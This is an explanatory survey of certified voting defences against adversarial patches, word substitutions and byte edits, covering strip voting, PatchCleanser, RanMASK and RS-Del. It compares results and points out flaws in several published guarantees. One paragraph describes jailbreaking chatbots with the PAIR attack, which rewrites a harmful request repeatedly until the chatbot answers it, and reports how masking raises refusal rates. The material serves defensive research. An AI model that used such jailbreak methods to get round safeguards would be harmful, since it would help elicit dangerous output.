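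That gain may not carry over to random ablation. The vision transformers in these defences divide an image into 196 square patches and can skip any patch that is completely hidden. Jain and colleagues found that skipping patches largely avoids the errors caused by blacking them out. But 1,000 visible pixels scattered over an ImageNet photograph leave only about one of the 196 patches completely hidden. The others contain an average of about five visible pixels, so the network still has to learn to use patches that are almost entirely hidden.

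## Showing the classifier one strip at a time

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign changes many pixels in one place. Researchers usually model this as a square patch, m pixels wide, that the attacker can put anywhere in the image and fill with any colours. A defence against scattered changes also works against a patch, since repainting a 5 × 5 square is one way to change 25 pixels. But its guarantee also has to cover every other way of changing 25 pixels, which makes it very weak. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), Levine and Feizi tested their earlier defence on MNIST with patches of this size. It certified at most 8.0% of the images, and clean accuracy at that setting was only 32.3%. With 20 pixels visible, clean accuracy was 90.3% but certified accuracy was 0.15%.

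They therefore changed which pixels the base classifier sees. Each remnant shows only one vertical strip of the image, s pixels wide, or one square block. A strip 4 pixels wide in a 32 × 32 image contains 128 pixels. If the defence scattered 128 visible pixels at random, part of a 5 × 5 patch would appear in about 97% of the remnants. With strips, part of the patch appears in only 25% of them.

A strip can start at any column and wraps around to the left edge if it runs past the right, so a 32-pixel-wide image has 32 strips. The defence classifies all of them, so its vote counts are exact and its guarantee has no sampling error. It needs 32 runs of the base classifier instead of 10,000 or more.

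### How many strips a patch can touch

Suppose the patch occupies columns j to j + m − 1. A strip that starts at column i occupies columns i to i + s − 1. The two overlap when i is at least j − s + 1 and at most j + m − 1, which gives m + s − 1 possible starting columns. The attacker can therefore take at most m + s − 1 votes from the leading label and give them all to the runner-up. If the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction is safe when

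n₁ − n₂ > 2(m + s − 1).

This is the margin condition from scattered ablation with Δ = (m + s − 1)/w, where w is the width of the image. The height of the patch does not appear in it because every strip runs from the top of the image to the bottom, so a certificate against a 5 × 5 patch also covers a full-height band 5 pixels wide.

With w = 32, s = 4 and m = 5, a patch touches at most 8 strips, so the leader must be more than 16 votes ahead. Suppose 23 strips vote "ship", 5 vote "aeroplane" and 4 vote for other labels. The lead is 18, and the worst attack leaves "ship" ahead by 15 to 13. With a count of 22 to 6, the worst attack would produce a tie at 14. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the label that comes first in the list of classes, so they can certify a lead of exactly 16 when the leader comes before the runner-up.

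The condition assumes that all 8 touched strips voted for the leader. Because the defence has a record of every vote, it can check each patch position separately. Suppose the count is 20 to 6, a lead of only 14, and the strips touched at one position gave 5 votes to the leader, 2 to the runner-up and 1 to another label. The leader keeps 15 votes and the runner-up can reach at most 4 + 8 = 12, so a patch there cannot change the result. If every position passes this test, the image gets a certificate. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this count as the basis of several patch defences.

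### How strip width changes the two accuracies

The strip width s plays the same role as k in scattered ablation. A wider strip shows the base classifier more of the image, but a patch also touches more of the strips. The first version of *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* includes a full sweep of s for 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10.

| Strip width (s) | Lead must exceed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
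|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 72.6% | 51.1% |
| 2 | 12 | 77.5% | 54.1% |
| 4 | 16 | 83.9% | 57.8% |
| 6 | 20 | 87.9% | 56.2% |
| 8 | 24 | 90.5% | 53.0% |
| 10 | 28 | 91.5% | 49.6% |
| 11 | 30 | 92.3% | 46.7% |

Narrowing the strip below a width of 4 lowers both clean and certified accuracy. Widening it beyond 4 at first raises clean accuracy more than it lowers certified accuracy, with a gain of 6.6 points and a loss of 4.8 points between widths 4 and 8. At a width of 11, clean accuracy is within a point of the 93.0% that Levine and Feizi measured for an undefended network in their earlier paper. A certificate at that width requires the classifications of almost all 32 strips to match, which happened for 46.7% of the images.

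On separate test images, a width of 4 gave 83.8% clean and 57.6% certified accuracy. The only earlier certified defence against patches, which calculates the range of values that each neuron can take, reached 47.8% and 30.3%. On MNIST, the earlier defence had higher certified accuracy (60.4% versus 52.4%) but lower clean accuracy (92.0% versus 96.5%).

Strips also did slightly better than blocks. A 12 × 12 block contains 144 pixels, and a 5 × 5 patch touches 16 × 16 = 256 of the 1,024 possible blocks. That is a quarter of the votes, the same share as for strips of width 4. These blocks gave 86.4% clean accuracy and 55.7% certified accuracy, the best for any block size.

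Many strips of an MNIST image show only black background, so a base classifier that must choose a digit chooses arbitrarily on them. Levine and Feizi let the classifier vote for every label whose score exceeds a threshold, or for none if no score does. In the published version of *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, this raised the best certified accuracy on MNIST validation images from 22.2% to 53.2%. It added less than a point on CIFAR-10, where every strip shows some of the scene. Exact counting mattered more on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy dropped from 57.4% to 50.4% when they sampled the strips at random and used the majority condition.

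### Vision transformers on ImageNet

The first ImageNet result was poor. In early 2020, Levine and Feizi reported 43.1% clean and 14.5% certified accuracy against patches 42 pixels wide, about 2% of the image, and later revised the figures to 44.6% and 13.9%. They tried only one strip width, chosen by a rule of thumb from the smaller datasets.

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) kept the voting rule and changed the base classifier. The table gives its results for patches 32 pixels wide, which again cover 2% of the image. ViT-S is a transformer slightly smaller than ResNet-50, and ViT-B is about four times as large as ViT-S.

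| Base classifier | Strip width | Undefended accuracy | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| ViT-S | 19 | 79.9% | 63.5% | 31.6% |
| ViT-B | 19 | 81.8% | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| ViT-B | 37 | 81.8% | 73.2% | 38.2% |

A strip 19 pixels wide usually overlaps only 28 of a vision transformer's 196 square tiles, and the network skips the rest. Skipping made the defence much faster but hardly changed its accuracy. The transformer's gain in accuracy over a convolutional network probably comes from its ability to combine information from all the remaining tiles from the first layer. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first and has to process the hidden ones as well.

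Roughly half of the gap between the ResNet and ViT-S in the table came from the strip width. When the ResNet was trained and tested on strips 37 pixels wide, its certified accuracy rose to 27%, about 6 points below the best result for ViT-S.

Clean accuracy could also be raised with much less loss of certified accuracy than on CIFAR-10. Widening the strips for ViT-B from 19 to 37 pixels raised the required lead from 100 to 136 of the 224 votes. Certified accuracy stayed the same because the wider strips also produced better votes, and clean accuracy rose by almost 4 points.

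With strips of width 19, labelling 1,024 images took 149.5 seconds for ResNet-50 and 31.5 seconds for the much larger ViT-B. Using only every tenth strip reduced ViT-B's time to 3.2 seconds, with 68.3% clean and 36.9% certified accuracy. An undefended ResNet-50 took 0.67 seconds.

### Hiding a small area instead

Even the best of these classifiers lost more than 8 points of clean accuracy, because each vote still came from a small part of the image. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, instead hides a small square and shows the rest. It uses a grid of square masks, large enough and close enough together that at least one completely covers a patch in any position (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*).

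1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every possible second mask. If the label stays the same throughout, return it.
3. If no minority label survives this test, return the majority label.

The defence certifies a clean image if the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. The procedure then returns the correct label even if an attacker adds a patch, provided that one of the masks, A, covers it. Applying A to the attacked image gives the same result as applying it to the clean image, so the label under A is correct and remains correct under any second mask. If all the labels in step 1 agree, they are correct because A's label is among them. A wrong label in the minority fails step 2 because one of the second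 masks is A, which hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the wrong label has the majority, A's label is in the minority and passes step 2.

With PatchCleanser, the classifier sees most of the image each time, so clean accuracy hardly falls. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested it using a vision transformer on ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image. Clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended transformer, and certified accuracy was 62.1%.

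This certificate has two drawbacks that strip voting avoids. The number of classifications grows with the square of the number of masks, and the masks have to suit a patch size chosen in advance. The certificate gives no guarantee against a patch larger than the masks, while a set of strip votes can be checked against any patch width.

Lyu and colleagues try to remove the first drawback with a single round of masking. Each possible patch lies under exactly six masks. If the labels disagree, their rule returns the label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if no label does. They report 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy, but the rule does not seem to support the guarantee, so the 75.5% should not be treated as proved. Suppose the six masks that cover the patch give the correct label, one other mask also gives it, and all the rest give the same wrong label. The correct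 label then has seven votes, no label has exactly six, and the rule returns the wrong one.

### When one mask hides the deciding detail

High clean accuracy does not ensure a useful certificate. Saxena and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to photographs of German traffic signs, using 36 masks against patches that covered 2.4% of the image. They compared ordinary training with training on images covered by random pairs of the defence's masks, which were placed more often over the centre.

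| Classifier | Training | Undefended accuracy | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | ordinary | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% |
| Small convolutional network | with masks | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50 | with masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

With ordinary training, the defence labelled about 95% of the signs correctly and certified almost none. A correct label on a clean image usually requires the network to be right under a majority of the 36 single masks, while a certificate requires it to be right under all 666 pairs. The small network misclassified about 3% of the signs when a mask was at the edge of the image, but 50% to 59% when it was over the centre, because it hid the digits or the symbol. Speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits, and the defence certified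 none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

Training with masks lowered the defence's clean accuracy by 0.6 to 2.4 points and raised its certified accuracy by more than 50 points. It also helped against actual patches designed to fool the undefended network. The ordinary ResNet-50 was slightly less accurate with PatchCleanser (74.6%) than without it (76.6%), but the one trained with masks reached 85.7%. Saxena and colleagues trained each network once and tested on 2,000 images, which is ample for differences of this size.

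Strips do worse on these signs. With patches of the same relative size, Zhou, Wang and colleagues measured 73.0% clean and 30.1% certified accuracy for a vision transformer given one strip at a time. The comparison is inexact because the networks and test images differ, but a strip that misses a sign's centre contains very little that identifies the sign.

### Guarantees for several labels

The small-mask certificate works only for a single label, because it depends on complete agreement. Vote counts contain more information, and Zhou and colleagues use them in a method called CostCert to prove that the true label stays among the top few predictions.

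In their example, 17 strips give "panda" 9 votes, "dog" 4 and "cat" 4, and a patch touches three strips that all voted "panda". The untouched strips give them 6, 4 and 4 votes. To push "panda" out of the top two, the attacker has to give "dog" and "cat" two more votes each, but controls only three. Earlier methods compared "panda" with each rival separately, which in effect let the attacker use the same three votes twice. CostCert adds up the votes the attacker would need at each patch position and certifies the image if the total is always more than a patch can affect.

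The ImageNet results below are for patches covering 2% of the image, with strips 19 pixels wide.

| Labels returned | Clean accuracy | Certified, rivals compared separately | Certified, CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 49.8% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 87.7% | 52.1% | 66.4% |

The figures rise down each column because the task gets easier. The last two columns use the same votes, so the gains of 9.6 points for three labels and 14.3 for five come only from the better count.

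### Images that already carry a patch

The certified accuracies so far are for clean test images. A deployed system receives images that may already carry a patch, and its operator would like to know whether to trust a particular label. Yatsura and colleagues proposed checking whether the defence can prove that no patch would change the label of the received image. If it can, that label must match the one it would give the clean original, because restoring the original pixels changes only the area covered by one patch.

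PatchCleanser cannot provide this proof for an image whose label the attacker has changed. The proof would require every masked copy to have the same label as the unmasked image, but the mask that covers the patch restores the original label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using up to four masks. It looks for one mask after which adding any three more leaves the label unchanged. The first mask can remove the existing patch, and the others allow for a second patch.

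On ImageNet, they compared MRCert with PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and with VOT, a recent voting defence. The last column gives the share of test images for which the defence can certify the clean image and every patched version of it.

| Patch width | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified with or without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | VOT | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
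| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 pixels | VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert loses almost no clean accuracy compared with PatchCURE, but its ordinary certified accuracy is 6 to 14 points lower because its classifier has to handle more hidden areas. At 32 pixels, VOT certifies slightly more clean images than MRCert, although its clean accuracy is 10 points lower.

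In a test with real attacks on 500 images, MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1% of the images on which a 16-pixel patch had fooled the undefended model. With a 32-pixel patch, the figure was 24.8%. PatchCURE certified none of these images, although it labelled more of the 500 patched images correctly. Such a certificate shows only that the patch has not changed the defence's answer. A defence that would have mislabelled the clean image can certify the same wrong label on the patched one, which is one reason clean accuracy still matters.

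### Chunks of executable files

Strip voting also works on a sequence of bytes. Saha and colleagues applied it to malware detection in 2023 under the name DRSM. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a version that cuts a file into non-overlapping chunks of z bytes. The base classifier labels each chunk as malicious or harmless, and each label counts as a vote.

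A file of one million bytes has 100 chunks of 10,000 bytes. An attacker who overwrites 5,000 consecutive bytes can touch at most two of them, so the leading label must be ahead by more than four votes, and 53 to 47 is enough. But a malicious program may have few chunks that contain anything recognisably malicious, so even this small lead can be hard to reach.

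## Masking words in text classifiers

Random ablation also works on text, with words masked instead of pixels. Zeng and colleagues posted their version, RanMASK, in 2021 and published it in 2023. Texts differ in length, so RanMASK masks a fixed percentage of the words rather than keeping a fixed number. Masking 90% of the words leaves 4 visible in a 40-word news item and 20 in a 200-word one.

Language models such as BERT and RoBERTa learn by predicting words that a special mask token has replaced. They therefore already have a symbol for "no information" and have trained on a great deal of incomplete text before becoming classifiers. Zeng and colleagues used RoBERTa as the base classifier and trained it further on texts with the same share of words masked as at test time.

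### Which changes the guarantee covers

The certificate covers any replacement of up to r words, whether by synonyms, misspellings or nonsense. SAFER, an earlier certified defence, covered only synonyms from a list that the defender had to know in advance. Attackers can use a longer list, generate synonyms with a language model or misspell words.

However, the certificate holds only if the words stay in their positions. Inserting one word at the start of a text moves every later word along by one, so a single insertion voids the certificate, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED*. Zeng and colleagues suggest treating an insertion as a replacement, by adding a blank to the original text at the same place. But the defence would then have to certify a version of the text for each place where a blank could go, instead of the text it received. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge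 that RanMASK gives no guarantee against deleted words.

### Masking rates on news items and film reviews

Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK on AG News, which contains news items on four topics, and on SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They used 1,000 texts from each and 5,000 votes per text.

| Words masked | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, median radius | SST-2, clean accuracy | SST-2, median radius |
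|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 89.3% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | not reported | not reported |

Undefended RoBERTa models scored about 94% on both datasets. On AG News, masking up to 70% of the words did not measurably lower accuracy, given that a sample of 1,000 texts has a margin of error of more than a point. Huang and colleagues later repeated the experiment on all 7,600 test items. Their undefended model scored 94.8%, and RanMASK scored 93.9% with 80% of the words masked, 92.4% with 90% and 88.9% with 95%. Hiding 90% of the words lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 14.8 points when Levine and Feizi hid 93% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images. A news item usually contains many words that indicate its topic, so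 a few of them are often enough to classify it.

The published radii appear to be one word too high. With 40% of the words masked, each word is visible in 60% of the copies. An attacker who changes one word can therefore affect a majority of the votes, so no text can have a certified radius of 1. The same is true whenever the defence masks half of the words or fewer, yet the table gives a radius of 1 at 40% and 50%. The likely cause is the published algorithm, which raises the radius one word at a time until the condition fails and then returns the radius that failed.

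Subtracting one gives a median of 0 words on AG News at 40% masking and 4 words at 90%. This correction fits the medians Huang and colleagues found, which were 2, 4 and 4 words at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, where Zeng and colleagues had reported 3, 5 and 5. On SST-2, the corrected median is 0 up to 60% masking and 1 at 70% and 80%, so protecting half of the sentences against a single changed word lowers clean accuracy by about 11 points.

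### Why short texts gain little

The maximum certifiable radius depends mainly on the percentage of words that stay visible. At the same percentage, a long text has only a slightly higher maximum than a short one, but the classifier receives far more words as input.

| Words visible | Maximum radius, 20-word text | Maximum radius, 200-word text |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 (4 words visible) | 3 (40 words visible) |
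| 10% | 5 (2 words visible) | 6 (20 words visible) |
| 5% | 9 (1 word visible) | 13 (10 words visible) |
| exactly 4 words | 2 | 31 |

If four visible words are enough to identify the label, a defence can certify up to 31 changed words in the long text but only 2 in the short one. Most SST-2 sentences have 20 words or fewer. Certifying two changed words in a 20-word sentence with four visible requires the correct label to get more than 86.8% of the votes. Masking all but two words would lower that threshold, but the classifier would then have to judge a review from those two words.

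Within AG News, RanMASK lost more clean accuracy on short items than on long ones. With 90% of the words masked, its clean accuracy on items of 11 to 20 words was 80.0%, compared with 93.1% for the undefended model. On items of 41 to 50 words, the two scored 93.0% and 94.0%. The shortest group makes up less than 3% of the test set, so its figures are rough.

Accuracy under masking depends on the task as well as the length of the text. A film review's verdict may depend on one or two words, and at 90% masking each of them is visible in only one copy in ten. Zeng and colleagues' SST-2 classifier had 49.6% accuracy at that rate, which is no better than guessing. Longer reviews do not necessarily solve this, since RanMASK's accuracy also fell to 50% when Huang and colleagues tested it on reviews averaging 231 words with 95% of the words masked.

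### What the factor β measures

RanMASK's certificate subtracts β·Δ, rather than Δ, from the leading label's vote share. Here β is that label's share of the votes among masked copies of the original text that leave at least one targeted word unmasked.

Zeng and colleagues justify β partly by the fragility of adversarial texts. In their preliminary experiments, masking a few words of an adversarial text often restored the correct label, and a masked copy that still contained some of the altered words often failed to fool the classifier. β does not measure any such fragility, because it depends only on votes for the original text. The bound still assumes that the attacker wins every vote it counts.

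To estimate β, they chose 200 random sets of words as possible targets and drew 10,000 masked copies for each set. They discarded the copies that showed none of the targeted words, calculated the leading label's share of the rest, and averaged these shares over the 200 sets. The average was almost identical to the overall vote share p, as an average over random sets must be, so they used p in place of β.

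An attacker can pick a set with a higher β. Suppose each copy of a 40-word football report shows four words. The classifier votes "sports" for 80% of the copies, including all of the 35.5% that show at least one of four players' names, and "business" for the rest. RanMASK's condition gives 0.80 × (1 − 0.355), or about 0.516, so it certifies the text against four changed words. But an attacker who replaces the four names could reduce "sports" to 44.5% of the votes, and "business" would win.

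The guarantee therefore does not hold if β is an average, and the vote share alone is not enough to derive a useful worst-case β. It implies only that β is at most p/Δ, which is above 1 whenever p is above one half and Δ is below one half. A defence could estimate β for each word and use the largest value, which would be practical for one changed word, but for five changed words it would have to check 658,008 sets of words in a 40-word text.

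### Radii with β set to 1

The table shows the vote share needed to certify a 40-word text with four visible words. The third column uses the full Δ, and the fourth replaces β with p, as RanMASK does.

| Changed words | Δ | Share needed, β = 1 | Share needed, β = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 0.192 | 69.2% | 61.9% |
| 3 | 0.277 | 77.7% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 0.355 | 85.5% | 77.6% |
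| 5 | 0.427 | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 0.493 | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| 7 | 0.552 | impossible | impossible |

For most vote shares, using the average (β = p) instead of β = 1 adds at most one word to the certified radius. At a vote share of 80%, the radius is three changed words with β = 1 and four with β = p. On AG News at 90% masking, a corrected median radius of four implies a median vote share between roughly 78% and 87%. Over most of that range, the radius with β = 1 would be three. The published median of five words therefore falls to about three when the certificate covers every possible choice of words.

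Comparing the leading label with the runner-up is a sound way to recover some of the difference. If "sports" has 80% of the votes and no other topic has more than 8%, its lead is at least 72 points, which is just over twice Δ for four words, so the text has a valid radius of 4.

Using p for β does not change the maximum certifiable radius, because β is 1 when the vote is unanimous. Zeng and colleagues certify changes to about 11.6% of the words in a news item, while Levine and Feizi certify changes to about 1% of the pixels in an MNIST image. Most of this difference comes from the number of words or pixels left visible, although Zeng and colleagues attribute it to β. A classifier can often recognise a news topic from four words, which allows a maximum radius of 15% of a 40-word text. Recognising a digit takes about 45 pixels, which limits the radius to 1.4% of the image.

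### Filling in the masked words

A defence can also replace the masked words with plausible ones before it classifies the text. The worst-case certificate with the full Δ still holds if the replacements depend only on the visible words, as with inpainting for images.

*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) uses one BERT model to fill in the masked words and another, trained on complete texts, to label the result. MaskPure can use the same classifier at every masking rate, whereas RanMASK needs a new one for each. MaskPure's clean accuracy on AG News was no higher than RanMASK's at any masking rate that both papers report.

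| Words masked | RanMASK, clean accuracy | MaskPure, clean accuracy | Published median radius, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 1 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 2 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 93.1% | 2 |

Gietz and Kalita note that the comparison is not entirely fair, because RanMASK used the newer RoBERTa. They also replaced β with p. Their radii have the same apparent error as RanMASK's, since they report a radius of 1 with only 10% of the words masked.

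*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares RanMASK with the paper's own method, SelfDenoise, on equal terms. Both methods use the same language model, Alpaca, without training it on masked text. SelfDenoise first uses Alpaca to fill in the masked words and then to label the completed text.

| Dataset | Alpaca, no defence | RanMASK, clean accuracy | SelfDenoise, clean accuracy |
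|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.0% | 84.0% | 90.0% |
| AG News | 85.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

Filling in the masked words recovered all of the lost accuracy on SST-2 and most of it on AG News, although a difference of 2 points on 200 texts could be due to chance. These results are for a masking rate of only 5%, at which neither method can certify a prediction against even one changed word.

For certified accuracy, Zhang and colleagues chose the best masking rate for each size of attack. When the attacker could change 5% of the words, SelfDenoise certified 11.5% more texts than RanMASK on SST-2 and 26.3% more on AG News. These must be relative increases, because the test used 100 texts, so a difference in percentage points would be a whole number.

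SelfDenoise made those gains without filling in words. At masking rates of 70% and above, it removes the mask tokens and passes on only the visible words, because Alpaca cannot recover the original meaning from so few of them. The best masking rates for attacks on 5% of the words were all in that range. SelfDenoise filled in words only for smaller attacks, of up to 4% on SST-2 and 2% on AG News. In a 20-word sentence, 4% is less than one word, so a certificate at that size does not cover changing even one word.

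Filling in the masked words seems to help a model that has not learned to handle masked text, at least when few words are missing. There is no evidence yet that it improves on RoBERTa trained with masks, or that it raises certified accuracy at the high masking rates needed for certification. It also doubles the number of model calls, from 500 to 1,000 for each text that Zhang and colleagues certified.

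### When voting misleads the attack

Tests against real attacks can make masked classifiers look more robust than they are. Many attacks on text change one word at a time and keep the change that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct label. If the defence returns only vote counts, most single-word changes barely alter them, so the attack has little basis for choosing between changes.

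Zeng and colleagues used TextFooler, an attack that substitutes synonyms, to show that a masked classifier's accuracy under attack can depend on what it outputs. On AG News, a BERT classifier with 5% of the words masked kept 68.6% accuracy when it output votes, but only 13.2% when it output the average of the base classifier's scores. The undefended model kept 5.6%. MaskPure's accuracy against DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, was also lower with average scores, at 68.9% compared with 87.8% when it output only the winning label.

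Zeng and colleagues also tried masking unlikely words more often, since an attacker's replacements tend to fit the context less well. With 30% of the words masked on SST-2, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.9% to 23.4% and lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points. The formula for Δ assumes that the choice of masked words does not depend on the text, so it does not apply to this version, where an attacker can influence that choice by changing the words.

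### Chatbots and search engines

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, extended SelfDenoise to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot answer harmful requests. They tested 50 harmful requests with an attack called PAIR, which rewrites a request up to 20 times. The chatbot recognised and refused 28% of the requests without a defence, 66% with 30% of the words masked, and 68% when it filled in the masked words first. With 5% masked, filling in the words raised the refusal rate from 40% to 64%. These results cover one attack and come without a certificate. Every request was harmful, so the results do not show how masking affects answers to ordinary questions.

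In December 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues applied random masking to search in *RobustMask*. Their system reorders a list of documents by relevance to a query. An attacker edits a low-ranked document to push it into the top ten. RobustMask compares documents in pairs, using many masked copies, and certifies that changing a limited number of words cannot move a document into the top ten from outside it.

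On MS MARCO, a standard set of search queries, RobustMask's masking lowered two measures of ranking quality by 1% to 2%. Both measures are higher when relevant documents appear near the top. CertDR, an earlier certified defence limited to synonyms, lowered them by 3% to 5%. RobustMask certified the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. RobustMask also reduced the success rate of PRADA, an attack that substitutes words, from 57.4% to 16.7%.

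Liu and colleagues also report certifying more than 20% of the top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of their content. A worst-case count of majority votes would allow far less for a classifier, because changing 30% of a long document would affect 51% of the copies even if each copy showed just two words. The 30% figure is therefore not comparable with the radii for text classifiers that use the full Δ.

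## Deleting bytes and words, and guarantees against insertions

RanMASK's certificate no longer holds if an attacker inserts a single word, and byte ablation has the same weakness. Suppose a file contains the eight bytes A B C D E F G H. An attacker adds X at the front and drops H from the end, which gives X A B C D E F G. The files are two edits apart, but they differ at all eight positions, so their Hamming distance is the largest possible.

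Ablation has no defence against a byte inserted at the start of the input, which shifts every other byte by one position. If the input begins with ABCDE, a copy that shows positions 2 and 5 contains B and E before the attack and A and D after it. Every copy that shows at least one byte changes, so the proof cannot treat any of their votes as unaffected.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, describes this attack better. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another, and here it is 2. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) gave the first edit-distance certificate for a voting defence on sequences. The defence deletes bytes instead of hiding them. It removes each byte independently with probability q, the deletion rate, closes the gaps and passes the shorter sequence to the base classifier.

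If a copy keeps only A and D, the base classifier receives "A D" from either version of the file, because the copy doesn't record the bytes' original positions. An inserted byte can therefore affect a vote only if it is not deleted. The defence itself only deletes units, which is enough because two sequences that share most of their units can produce mostly the same shortened copies.

### The proof through the longest common subsequence

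Suppose q is 0.9 and the leading label has a vote share p on the text "the film was very good". An attacker can make one edit in three ways:

- **Insertion.** The attacker adds "not". In 90% of the new copies that word is missing, and these copies are distributed exactly like copies of the original. The label keeps a share of at least 0.9p.
- **Deletion.** The attacker removes "very". The new copies are distributed like those original copies that had already lost "very", which were 90% of the total. Among these, the label had at least p − 0.1 of the whole vote, so its new share is at least (p − 0.1)/0.9.
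- **Substitution.** The attacker changes "good" to "bad". Copies that contain neither word are equally likely before and after, so the label loses at most 0.1.

For several edits at once, the proof uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of units that appears in the same order in both the original and the altered version. Let the original have n units, the altered version n′ and the common subsequence ℓ.

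1. A copy of the original consists only of common units if the defence deletes the other n − ℓ. This happens with probability q^(n − ℓ).
2. The leading label must have at least p − 1 + q^(n − ℓ) of the vote from such copies, even if it won every other copy.
3. Each of these copies has a counterpart made from the altered sequence. The counterpart keeps the same units, so it gets the same label, but it requires n′ − n more deletions. Its probability is therefore q^(n′ − n) times as large.
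4. In the worst case, the attacker wins all the remaining votes.

The label's share after the attack is therefore at least

q^(n′ − n) · (p − 1 + q^(n − ℓ)).

Substitutions turn out to be the most damaging edits, because each one removes an original unit and also adds a new one. With r substitutions, the bound becomes p − 1 + q^r. If the label must keep half of the votes, the certified radius for any mixture of edits is

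r = ⌊log(1.5 − p) / log q⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

With a 99% deletion rate and a 95% vote share, this guarantees the prediction against up to 59 edits. The limit rises to 63 if the attacker can only insert, and to 229 if the attacker can only delete. Any remnant of the input after an attacker's deletions could also have come from the original, so a unanimous vote would be safe against any number of deletions.

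The loss from r edits, Δ = 1 − q^r, is the same as for a defence that hides each unit independently, so protecting against insertions does not increase Δ. Any loss of accuracy has to come from the base classifier's votes, because its input no longer shows how far apart the units were.

Huang and colleagues could not show that their bound is the best possible. The usual method compares how likely each remnant is before and after the attack, but in a sequence with many repeated bytes, the same remnant can result from an enormous number of different deletions. Their proof instead matches up one set of deletions and assumes the worst case for the rest. Checking every altered file directly is infeasible, since more than 10^308 files lie within 128 edits of any given one.

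### Detecting malware from one byte in a hundred

Huang and colleagues tested the defence on MalConv, a convolutional network that reads the raw bytes of a program and labels it malicious or benign. They used two collections of Windows programs, Sleipnir2 and VTFeed. Sleipnir2 combines malware from a public archive with benign programs from a Windows installation. VTFeed contains files submitted over two weeks in 2020 to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products.

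A new network was trained for each deletion rate, and its threshold was set so that about 0.5% of harmless test files would be flagged as malicious. Each file received 1,000 votes to choose the label and 4,000 to certify it at 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Maximum certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | undefended | 98.9% | none | none |
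| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| Sleipnir2 | 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |
| VTFeed | undefended | 98.9% | none | none |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 68 |

On Sleipnir2, raising the deletion rate from 90% to 99% multiplied the median certified radius by eleven without lowering clean accuracy. The trade-off between radius and clean accuracy begins only above 99%.

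These radii are large in bytes but small relative to the files. At 99.5% deletion, the median radius was about 0.06% of the file's size. The limit of 0.693/k from image ablation also applies to deletion, and each copy of a 250,000-byte file, roughly the typical size here, still contains 1,250 bytes.

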